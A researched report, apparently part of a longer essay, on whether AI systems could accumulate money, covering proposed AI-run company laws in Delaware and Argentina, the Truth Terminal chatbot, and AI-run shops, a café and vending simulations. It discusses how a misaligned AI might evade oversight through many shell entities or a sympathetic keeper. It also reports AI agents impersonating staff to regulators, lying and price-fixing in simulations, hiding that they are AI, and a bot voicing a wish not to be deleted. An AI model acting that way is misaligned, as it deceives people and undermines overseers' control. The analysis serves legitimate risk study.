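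Several of the people involved stand to gain. John Nay, co-author of the *Science* essay, heads Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. He and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who would chair the admissions committee, made the case for it in *Fortune*. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a ban would fail and that AI-run business would otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

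Delaware also has a financial interest in AICs. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of entity would be a huge benefit to the state's revenues. Delaware is competing for this business, as LoPucki predicted, but its draft regulates AICs much more heavily than ordinary LLCs, so his prediction is only half right so far. That could change if the sandbox goes well, because Patibanda-Sanchez wants to make the AIC permanent law afterwards.

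As of December 2026, the proposal is still a draft. Spotlight Delaware reported in June that legislators would probably introduce it in 2027. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who worked on it, said the General Assembly would not consider it before then.

### Argentina's automated company

Argentine law currently requires a company to have people behind it, either as members or as representatives of member companies, according to the business newspaper El Cronista. In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the general companies law of 1972. The bill, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), has more than 260 articles, most of them unrelated to AI.

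Article 14 creates the automated company in two short paragraphs. Any type of company can qualify if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human labour for its ordinary operations. It must declare this in its articles of association and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause. Article 14 does not require minimum capital, an approving committee, a log of the agent's actions or a way to shut it down.

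Milei calls the idea a "non-human corporation", which may have human shareholders but doesn't need them. He and Federico Sturzenegger, his minister of deregulation, set it out in a Financial Times article on 4 June, which PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* summarises. The bill still requires every company to have at least one "person" as a member, but that person can be another company. A single-member company can also own another single-member company, so there could be several layers of ownership. Milei and Sturzenegger wrote that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, but it is unclear whom the top company would name if no human owned it.

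Other parts of the bill would make it harder for an AI system to hide. Registered companies would have to publish the names and tax numbers of their founding members, and anyone could consult their files for free. The bill would prohibit people from lending their names to hidden members, and would make both liable without limit. A person who signed for an AI system as a favour, or for a few hundred dollars, could owe all of the company's debts. If someone used the company to break the law, courts could also set aside its separate legal personality without proof of intent to defraud. They could then pursue the person who controlled the company, if there was one.

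Unlike Delaware's committee, Argentina's registries would have very little discretion. The bill forbids them to issue rules that restrict what it allows or add conditions to it.

### The blockchain form and its humans

The bill also creates a company based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO runs on code stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep, and its members hold digital tokens in place of shares. Milei and Sturzenegger's main example of why DAOs need their own legal form is *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which a US federal court found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, where each partner can be personally liable for the partnership's debts.

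This is the most autonomous company in the bill, but it needs several people. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) lists three:

- A legal representative signs whatever requires a human signature.
- A promoter, who sets the company up, is liable without limit for its obligations at formation.
- A compliance officer is responsible for anti-money-laundering duties wherever those rules apply.

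The promoter's unlimited liability is temporary. Once the company is properly registered, it takes over the obligations from its formation, and the promoter no longer owes them to outsiders. Few people would accept unlimited liability for a machine they did not trust, so the promoter seems a strong safeguard during the founding period. But the promoter risks very little in the later years, when an AI system might be building up money.

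The administrators matter more over time, because the bill requires them to be human. They are liable for deliberate harm, for abusing their powers and for breaking the law or their instructions. It's less clear how much they would owe for failing to understand a program they followed in good faith.

The bill also requires the company's founding document to explain how the tokens' code ensures that only identified holders can acquire or transfer a stake. The company can be dissolved if someone changes the code so that it no longer does this. An AI system with an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet could not lawfully become a member, though it could still influence the human members.

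### Changes in the Argentine Senate

The bill met resistance in the Senate's General Legislation Committee over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Sturzenegger defended it there on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*, in La Nación).

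Days later the government made a concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), published on 20 August, concluded that this rules out a company with no human involvement.

That conclusion may be too strong. Bullrich referred to "responsables físicos", meaning human beings. But by the same account, the new wording would accept a human or a legal person, and the management body would need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. If a company can fill that role, one company could be responsible for another, and whether any human is involved would depend on who runs the responsible company. The effect of the concession will therefore depend on the final wording.

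A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, includes the phrase "human responsibility". The government's bill was still in committee in late August, with more hearings to come. There are no reports of a vote in either chamber since, so the government's bill appears to still be pending in December 2026.

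### Milei against Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei and Sturzenegger in the Financial Times on 8 June, arguing that legal status would give AI systems broad access to financial, economic and political systems. He also argued that an AI system might behave recklessly because it cannot go to prison. Milei and Sturzenegger had compared their reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company. Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

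Milei answered on 18 June in an official statement, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He mainly argues that a company has its own assets, which a victim can identify and a court can seize to pay a debt. He writes that the more dangerous AI-run firms are, the more we need to know which assets are available to pay claims against them. If an AI system cheated him, he would rather have a company to claim against than nothing.

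This is a good argument for software whose owner nobody can find, since its victims would otherwise have no one to sue. But usually a person or firm has deployed the AI agent and is already liable for its contracts. A victim could often recover more from them than from a new company with a few thousand dollars. In these cases, Milei's bill would shift the loss from the people who deployed the AI to the people it harmed, unless the company had to hold enough capital to cover it. Article 14 does not require that.

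Milei also finds a contradiction in Harari's view of punishment. Harari writes that an AI system has no reason to fear the law, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. If the second claim is true, Milei says, AI-run firms should be more careful than human executives, who only risk prison. That may be so, but such a system might well break the law to avoid bankruptcy. And if the same system runs several companies, the bankruptcy of one would not be like death to it.

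On empires, Milei replies that the Dutch East India Company could burn cities only because the Dutch state had given it armed force and the right to make treaties. An ordinary company has neither and must compete with other companies. He expects AI to make starting a business easier, which should lead to more and smaller firms. This matters for takeover because it suggests that legal personhood alone would not lead to one giant AI-run company. But the argument does not answer Harari's worry about access to the financial system, and it holds only if the small firms are really separate.

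### Many small companies on one model

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, gives reasons to doubt that assumption in *Personhood for AI Entities*, a paper about who pays when AI-run companies cause harm. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), lists three ways these companies differ from ordinary firms.

AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into many of them. Suppose a firm runs 100 delivery robots with $1 million of capital, and one robot causes a $1 million accident. If a single company owns all the robots, it can pay the victim in full. If the capital is split equally among 100 companies with one robot each, the victim gets $10,000, or 1 per cent of the loss. Putting five robots in each company raises the payment only to 5 per cent, and Zucca finds that even entities with a few units each keep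 most of the liability shield.

Insurance also depends on accidents happening mostly independently, so that the many customers who have no accident pay for the few who do. If all 100 companies run on one AI model, a single defect could cause 100 accidents in the same week. Zucca argues that the developer's incentive then matters most, and that under current rules the developer bears only a small part of the harm.

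Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. The lender may have to keep 5 per cent of the risk so that it has some reason to lend carefully. He calculates that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all the loss that the companies using its model could not pay.

Finally, he points out that insurance regulators may require a firm to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of possible years. The firm need not hold capital against a shared failure rarer than one year in 200, so the rule gives it almost no reward for preventing one.

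Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control, and require developers to pay for defects in their models and hold capital to cover those payments. Neither the Delaware draft nor Argentina's Article 14 does this. Delaware's sandbox would at least slow the splitting of a business into many entities, since each innovation needs its own application and the committee would notice a hundred applications from one firm. Argentina's registries would have no comparable reason to stop a firm from registering that many entities.

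The paper is about compensation, but the same splitting would make it harder to see how much money one AI system controlled. A thousand companies with $50,000 each would hold $50 million, and no single bank or registry would have much reason to add up the total. Nobody knows whether copies of a model would act together, so it is unclear whether to count this as one AI with $50 million or a thousand AIs with $50,000 each.

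### The effect on barriers to accumulation

| | Delaware draft | Argentine bill |
|---|---|---|
| Removes | The need for a human manager | The need for human staff, and perhaps for human shareholders |
| Keeps | A member that can see everything and close the company; bank checks | Human administrators in the blockchain form; unlimited liability for name-lenders; bank checks |
| Adds | Official approval, minimum capital, disclosure, records and an end date | A label in the name; identity checks on blockchain stakes |

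A misaligned AI would have little reason to choose Delaware's new form. It would have to ask a committee that includes the Attorney General for permission, announce itself to every trading partner and shut down within about two years. An ordinary LLC whose human manager approves whatever the software proposes has none of these requirements, and the draft doesn't change the rules for ordinary LLCs. An AIC could still be useful to an AI agent that began misbehaving after its owner had set it up in good faith, since the agent would already have legal control of a company's money. Even then, the owner could close the company as soon as they noticed the problem.

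Argentina's automated company would be more attractive than Delaware's, because it would be permanent and need no special approval. Its appeal would depend largely on whether the Senate requires a human to be responsible for it.

Neither bill solves the problem of opening a bank account. A US bank would still ask who is in charge, and an AIC's manager is by definition an AI agent. The member would presumably offer its human representative, and the bank would have to decide whether that was good enough. An AIC could hardly manage without an account, because the June draft counts money, currency and bank deposits as cash but does not mention stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. A company that held only stablecoins would therefore probably fail the draft's capital test. In April the billionaire Mark Cuban had called for a state to let anyone form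 a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, had replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox.

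## Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose fortune its maker holds

In October 2024, well before Delaware drafted its bill, a chatbot called Truth Terminal became known as the first AI millionaire. It posted crude jokes on X, and strangers sent cryptocurrency to a wallet linked to its name. The chatbot had no company, bank account or legal personhood. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, so the case does not seem to contradict the sceptic's argument.

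### The chatbot and its first grant

Helm, in The Information, describes Ayrey as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who likes to tinker with language models. In 2024, Ayrey set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other endlessly and put the results on a website. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the two copies made up a religion based on "goatse", an obscene picture notorious on the early web.

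According to Dodge's (2025) profile of Ayrey for the website Pirate Wires, Truth Terminal came out of this by accident. Ayrey wanted to train an AI version of himself on his chats with Claude, but an error in his code filled the training data with his remarks that Claude had refused to go along with. The resulting model was rude and attention-seeking, and it kept returning to the goatse religion. It also wrote that it did not want Ayrey to delete it and that it wanted to get onto other computers. The model was a version of Llama, which anyone can download. Ayrey adapted it with only about 500 megabytes of text, according to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

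Ayrey gave the model an X account in July 2024. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of its first few dozen followers and was soon negotiating with it in public. The bot posted that it needed money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security", and Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that Ayrey confirmed the money had arrived.

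Schmidt and Helm disagree about who received this money. Schmidt, in *When AI Agents Become Crypto Millionaires*, stresses that Andreessen sent it to an AI, not to a company or a human. Helm sees it as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. Helm's reading fits the law better, because Ayrey could own the bitcoin and an AI system could not.

### The GOAT token

The bot kept posting about its religion and predicted the arrival of something called "Goatseus Maximus". Around 10 October 2024, an anonymous developer used Pump.fun, a website for launching cryptocurrency tokens, to create a memecoin with that name, GOAT for short. A memecoin is a token based on a joke, with no business behind it. The bot endorsed GOAT, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice".

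Within a week, GOAT's total market value was more than $300 million, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) by Arkham, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency wallets. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* lists a peak price of $1.36 on 17 November, which valued the roughly one billion tokens at about $1.3 billion. By 19 December the total had fallen to $510 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

Andreessen has denied owning GOAT or having any connection to it. The summary of *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a podcast from his firm, credits his grant with sparking the bot's ambition to launch a token but attributes GOAT to an anonymous developer.

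The bot's wallet received only a small part of this. Arkham reports that an X user prompted the bot to set up a wallet, the bot replied with an address, and people quickly sent it tokens. By 15 October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, about 0.2 per cent of the supply. Other people held the rest, including traders who had bought early and could sell to later buyers. Ayrey told Agnew that many people were making a lot of money from the output of "what is basically — a baby".

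GOAT's success led fans and scammers to create thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour. They sent samples to its wallet, hoping the bot would mention the coins and push up their price. The best known was Fartcoin, which an unidentified person launched from a chatbot's idea. Its total value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. GOAT was soon no longer the largest holding in the wallet (Blockworks, *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*).

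### Reconciling the figures

Published estimates of the bot's fortune run from about half a million dollars to $43 million. They differ mainly because they come from different dates and count different tokens.

| Date | What the figure covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Andreessen's bitcoin | $50,000 |
| 15 October 2024 | The bot's wallet, nearly all of it GOAT | $656,000 |
| 17 November 2024 | The same 1.93 million GOAT at the highest price | $2.6 million (calculated) |
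| January 2025 | More than 500 kinds of token | $43 million |
| August 2026 | 0.5 per cent of all GOAT, if the foundation still holds it | $69,000 (calculated) |

Schmidt puts the fortune at $1.5 million but gives no date. The bot's own GOAT would have been worth that much when the price was about 78 cents, which it passed on the way up and again on the way down. Ayrey also had 1.25 million GOAT, which he said were gifts he had not traded. With his tokens included, the total would have reached $1.5 million at 47 cents. Schmidt could have used either count, so the figure is plausible, but it is of little use without a date.

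The $43 million figure comes from Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. More than $25 million of that total was a single gift of 90,000 BORI tokens, and another $7.4 million was Fartcoin. Only about $1.6 million was GOAT, whose price had fallen by more than three quarters since November.

These are paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price. That price may come from someone buying a few hundred dollars' worth, so it is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for $25 million worth. If someone created a million tokens, sold one to a friend for a dollar and gave the rest to a chatbot, this method would value the chatbot's holdings at $999,999. Vasileva writes that the tokens could not readily be sold "without essentially killing the projects".

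On 21 January 2025, an anonymous buyer bought 15 million of the gifted Fartcoin in a private sale, on the understanding that the buyer would not dump them on the market. At the market price two days later, they would have been worth about $22 million. The sale price is not public, but it was presumably lower because the holding was large and risky. The sale is still the best evidence that the gifts were worth millions of dollars to a buyer.

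Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, and the purchase turned out badly. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) reports that around this time an unnamed holder swapped $1.2 million of Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT. Many observers suspected the holder was connected to Truth Terminal. The amounts support this suspicion, because adding 3.07 million to the original 1.93 million gives 5 million GOAT, or 0.5 per cent of the supply, which is the share Vasileva gives for the bot's holding after the sale.

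Delta's price page *Goatseus Maximus* shows GOAT at 1.38 cents on 12 August 2026, and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* shows it 99 per cent below its peak. At that price, 5 million GOAT would be worth about $69,000, not much more than Andreessen's original grant, and the 3.07 million from the swap about $42,000. The current value of the whole fortune is unclear because it depends on how much of the Fartcoin money is left and whether anyone would buy the BORI.

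### Who held the keys and chose the posts

Ayrey had the secret key to the wallet. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes him saying the wallet "is managed by me" and says the bot could produce text and memes but could not create or trade tokens. When the anonymous buyer offered to buy the Fartcoin, Ayrey and a human finance committee accepted, according to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site.

On 23 October 2024, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered to set up a wallet that Truth Terminal would control. The bot had posted that it had no autonomy because it had no wallet. It responded by first asking Armstrong to tell it about Russell, and in particular what species Russell was, whereas a system bent on getting rich would have accepted. Russell may have been Armstrong's dog. The price of a memecoin named Russell jumped. There is no sign that the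 bot ever got the wallet.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the posts. Ayrey said in October 2024 that the bot wrote them without his intervention. But he told Agnew that he picks among the model's possible continuations and steers towards the novel ones, and he told Dodge that he doesn't let it post some things. These statements are compatible if the model wrote the words and Ayrey chose which ones people saw. He also built a filter to cut down the bot's exchanges about cryptocurrency, so he could turn off the activity that was bringing in the tokens.

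Ayrey had a good deal of power over other people's money. A post from the bot could move a token's price, and he could see the posts in advance while holding tokens himself. He promised not to trade on what he knew about the project's inner workings, but buyers had no way to check that he kept the promise.

The bot was also easy to manipulate. It once posted about a token because an X user had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. By Ayrey's account, a man in Australia hacked him, swindled people with tokens and gambled the money away in online casinos. An AI persona that people trust with their money is useful to anyone who can take over its account or use threats to make it post, and Truth Terminal had no defense against either.

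### Tax and the foundation

Ayrey may not have thought of the fortune as his, but IQ.wiki reports that existing law treated the bot's tokens as his personal property. Pandey writes in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that a review found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the running of the bot.

The tokens that strangers gave Truth Terminal could have bankrupted Ayrey. Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign them to the chatbot without landing Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. It's unclear which tax they had in mind, but if a tax authority valued the BORI tokens at $25 million and charged 30 per cent, Ayrey would owe $7.5 million in cash. To raise it he would have to sell BORI, and with so few buyers, selling would probably collapse the price long before he had $7.5 million.

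In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallets and intellectual property. It can hire staff, make grants and buy computer chips. A council of people he calls highly ethical is to act for the bot. Ayrey called the arrangement a temporary guardianship and said he hoped eventually to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity". He also said he would donate his own GOAT when that became practical.

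The foundation lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, so it serves roughly the same legal purpose as Bayern's LLC would for a vending machine program. But while the founder leaves in Bayern's scheme, Ayrey's council stays in place and could ignore the bot's requests, and the bot could not sue. The bot has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its money, so it doesn't seem set on keeping it.

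### Whether the bot earned the money

Schmidt writes that Truth Terminal "parlayed social media savvy and meme culture" into its fortune, and describes it as an influencer, a trader and an "independent economic actor". It was not a trader, because it could not trade. Humans launched GOAT, sent the tokens, held the key and negotiated the only known large sale.

The part about being an influencer is more defensible. Companies pay human influencers for publicity, and nobody doubts that they earn it. People sent tokens to Truth Terminal for a similar reason, and some got what they hoped for. If a human comedian had written the same posts and received the same tokens, we would probably say he had earned at least some of them, though we might also think he was very lucky.

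But an influencer normally agrees to do something in return for payment. Most of these senders had no agreement with anyone and were more like people who send free samples to a celebrity. The tokens cost them almost nothing to make, and their value depended on later buyers paying more than earlier ones. Ayrey also did some of the work by selecting the posts. It seems that the bot's persona attracted the money, with a lot of help, and that speculators set the amount.

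A fortune this large would probably be hard to make this way again. Truth Terminal was a novelty, and Andreessen's attention made it famous. Thousands of imitation coins followed within months, and the original has lost nearly all its value. An AI system that planned to finance itself this way would need another craze and have to sell before it ended, which most human speculators fail to do.

The case still counts against the sceptic's claim that an actor needs title or an account before it can gather resources. Nobody had to identify Truth Terminal before sending it tokens, and no bank could turn it away. Ayrey controlled the bot's access to the money, and he could have kept the money, given it away or deleted the model. But he was sympathetic, and he told Agnew that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". A misaligned AI with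 a similar keeper might achieve many of its goals without controlling the money itself, as long as the keeper was willing to do what it asked.

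## Shops run by AI agents and lawful business as a source of capital

Truth Terminal's money came from speculators, but most fortunes come from selling people things they want. Since 2025, AI agents have run a few small businesses with real customers, the first of which sold goods from an office fridge. Agents have become better at running businesses, though a shop and a café that AI agents opened in 2026 were still losing money that autumn.

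### Why honest income raises no alarm

If an AI agent runs a company's online candle shop, card payments come in from hundreds of buyers and money goes out to a wax supplier and a courier. A bank expects this pattern from a candle shop, so its monitoring software has nothing to flag. Because the trade is lawful, there is no victim to go to the police and the state has no ground for forfeiture.

The sceptic's premise about freezing money covers only money that an AI system gets by deceit, so it does not apply to lawful business. The premise about legal title still applies, because the candle shop needs an owner and an account. But an existing company already has both, so an AI agent that works for one can rely on them from its first day.

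Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its account of a 2025 shop experiment that more autonomous AI systems may in the longer term "have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". It added that criminals could use AI's business skills sooner, to fund their activities.

### Project Vend in 2025

Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. They put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's office, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, keep notes and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The customers were real and paid with real money. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also played the part of the wholesaler.

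Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It bought a lot of tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but resumed them within days.

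One night at the end of March, it also began to write as though it were human. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know exactly what caused this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, a change the company counts among the most useful. Anthropic added another agent as chief executive, which was less successful. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. By the end of the phase, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and the business had machines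 in San Francisco, New York and London.

The sums were small. In one message, the chief executive reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the difference. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000, before costs, for the seven vending machines the company was then running.

Claudius also risked breaking the law by accident. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. It offered another employee a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Earning money honestly avoids raising alarm only if the agent can tell what is legal, and in 2025 Claudius often needed a human's help to do so.

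The agent was also easy to cheat. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try a version of the shop. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

These results are old for this field. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said he did not think humans could do much better with the vending machine. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick a newer agent called Vendo. Vendo rejected an order backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of several real orders and recorded purchases it had not made.

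### Andon Market in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop, Andon Market, in the wealthy Cow Hollow district of San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave $100,000 and a corporate card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told it to open a shop and make a profit.

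Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and decided to sell books, candles, prints and games. It also hired staff. According to Claw Times, which draws on the company's own account and on NBC News, Luna had job adverts online within five minutes, using the company's articles of incorporation, and held about twenty video interviews with its camera off. It told candidates that it was an AI only if they asked.

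Some of Luna's mistakes were basic. SFist's *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI* (2026) reported that Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day, and the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes another mistake. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

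Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes an SFGate report, states that Luna, the AI agent running the shop, had $60,000 left and that revenue lagged far behind the token cost, the charge for running the AI model. The SFGate reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, found no other customers, and had to order a soda from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter.

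The real loss is probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and the shop also had to pay two full-time workers and buy stock. With so few sales, $40,000 could hardly have covered all of this, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the bills separately.

It is also unclear how much of the work of running the shop Luna does. Luna claims in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote two weeks after the shop opened, that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure of its strategy. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores its instructions, though he calls it a decent manager.

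In August, humans reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The founders say they want to learn what AI agents can handle and are not chasing retail margins. If so, they may tolerate losses that would lead an ordinary owner to replace the manager. But they told Luna to make a profit, and it has not made one.

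### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with an agent called Mona as its manager. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first and had moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by June. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that it set up electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened trade accounts with wholesalers. About thirty people, some with PhDs, answered its advert for a barista, and it chose a man who had made coffee for four years.

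Mona was much worse at ordering food. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where staff said they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes these stories from Andon Labs' account, which also describes the baristas' "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's odder purchases to customers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, also reports orders for 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Andon Labs' explanation is that Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fit within the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

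The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. By May it had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), though much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) found 18,486 kronor left of an initial 300,000 (about $28,000). Andon Labs may have put in more money, which would explain the larger starting figure. The new model had not fixed the ordering, since most of the menu was unavailable that day.

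By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many of those days the token cost matched or exceeded revenue, leaving nothing to pay for coffee, rent or the barista.

Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The agent had no legal standing but used the names of people who did, apparently without anyone telling it to. It is not clear why.

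### The people and companies behind the agents

Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner". In law Luna owns none of it. The list of things the agents needed from people or companies is fairly long:

| Act | The agent's part | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the premises | None | Andon Labs signed both leases |
| Starting capital | Deciding how to spend it | Andon Labs |
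| Bank account and card | Making payments | Andon Labs provides the card, and presumably holds the account |
| Purchases in Project Vend | Finding suppliers and prices | A human, whom Claudius had to ask before buying |
| Employment and payroll in San Francisco | Advertising, interviewing, setting shifts | Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the pay |
| Dismissal | A recommendation, after prompting | People at Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out |
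| Permits in Stockholm | Arranging them | Presumably Vectorview AB, the café's operating company |
| Physical work | Giving instructions | Shop clerks, baristas and Andon Labs staff |

The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* found the name Vectorview AB on the café's website, and Vectorview was Andon Labs' original name. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, so an ordinary company managed by an AI agent can evidently satisfy a strict regulator.

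The table supports the sceptic less than it first seems to. Luna could not have rented the shop or hired anyone by itself, but one willing company supplied almost everything in the right-hand column, and much of it was needed only once. After that, Luna could go on buying stock for months. Luna said it could not open an account on the discussion site Hacker News, even with permission, but it did have the use of a bank account.

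More companies may soon be in the same position. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its system that lets other people have AI agents run their businesses, with access to email, phone and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. Every business that joins will have an owner who has already passed the bank's checks.

### Simulated profits

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which an AI agent manages a vending machine for a year. The current version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent's score is its final account balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

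In a test published in the summer of 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 won with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because the estimate is for a machine without such rivals.

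Opus 5 earned some of this dishonestly. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the model lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements with rivals, signing price-fixing deals while secretly charging less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States. A real business that profited this way would give competitors and customers a reason to complain and would lose the main advantage of lawful trade.

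A good score also doesn't show that an agent could avoid much of what went wrong in San Francisco and Stockholm. The simulated agent starts with a machine, an account and a street full of customers, while Luna had to attract customers. One vending machine can also use only limited capital. An agent that turned a few hundred dollars into $11,000 could not necessarily turn $11,000 into $250,000, because people on the street would still buy the same number of drinks.

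### Paid remote work

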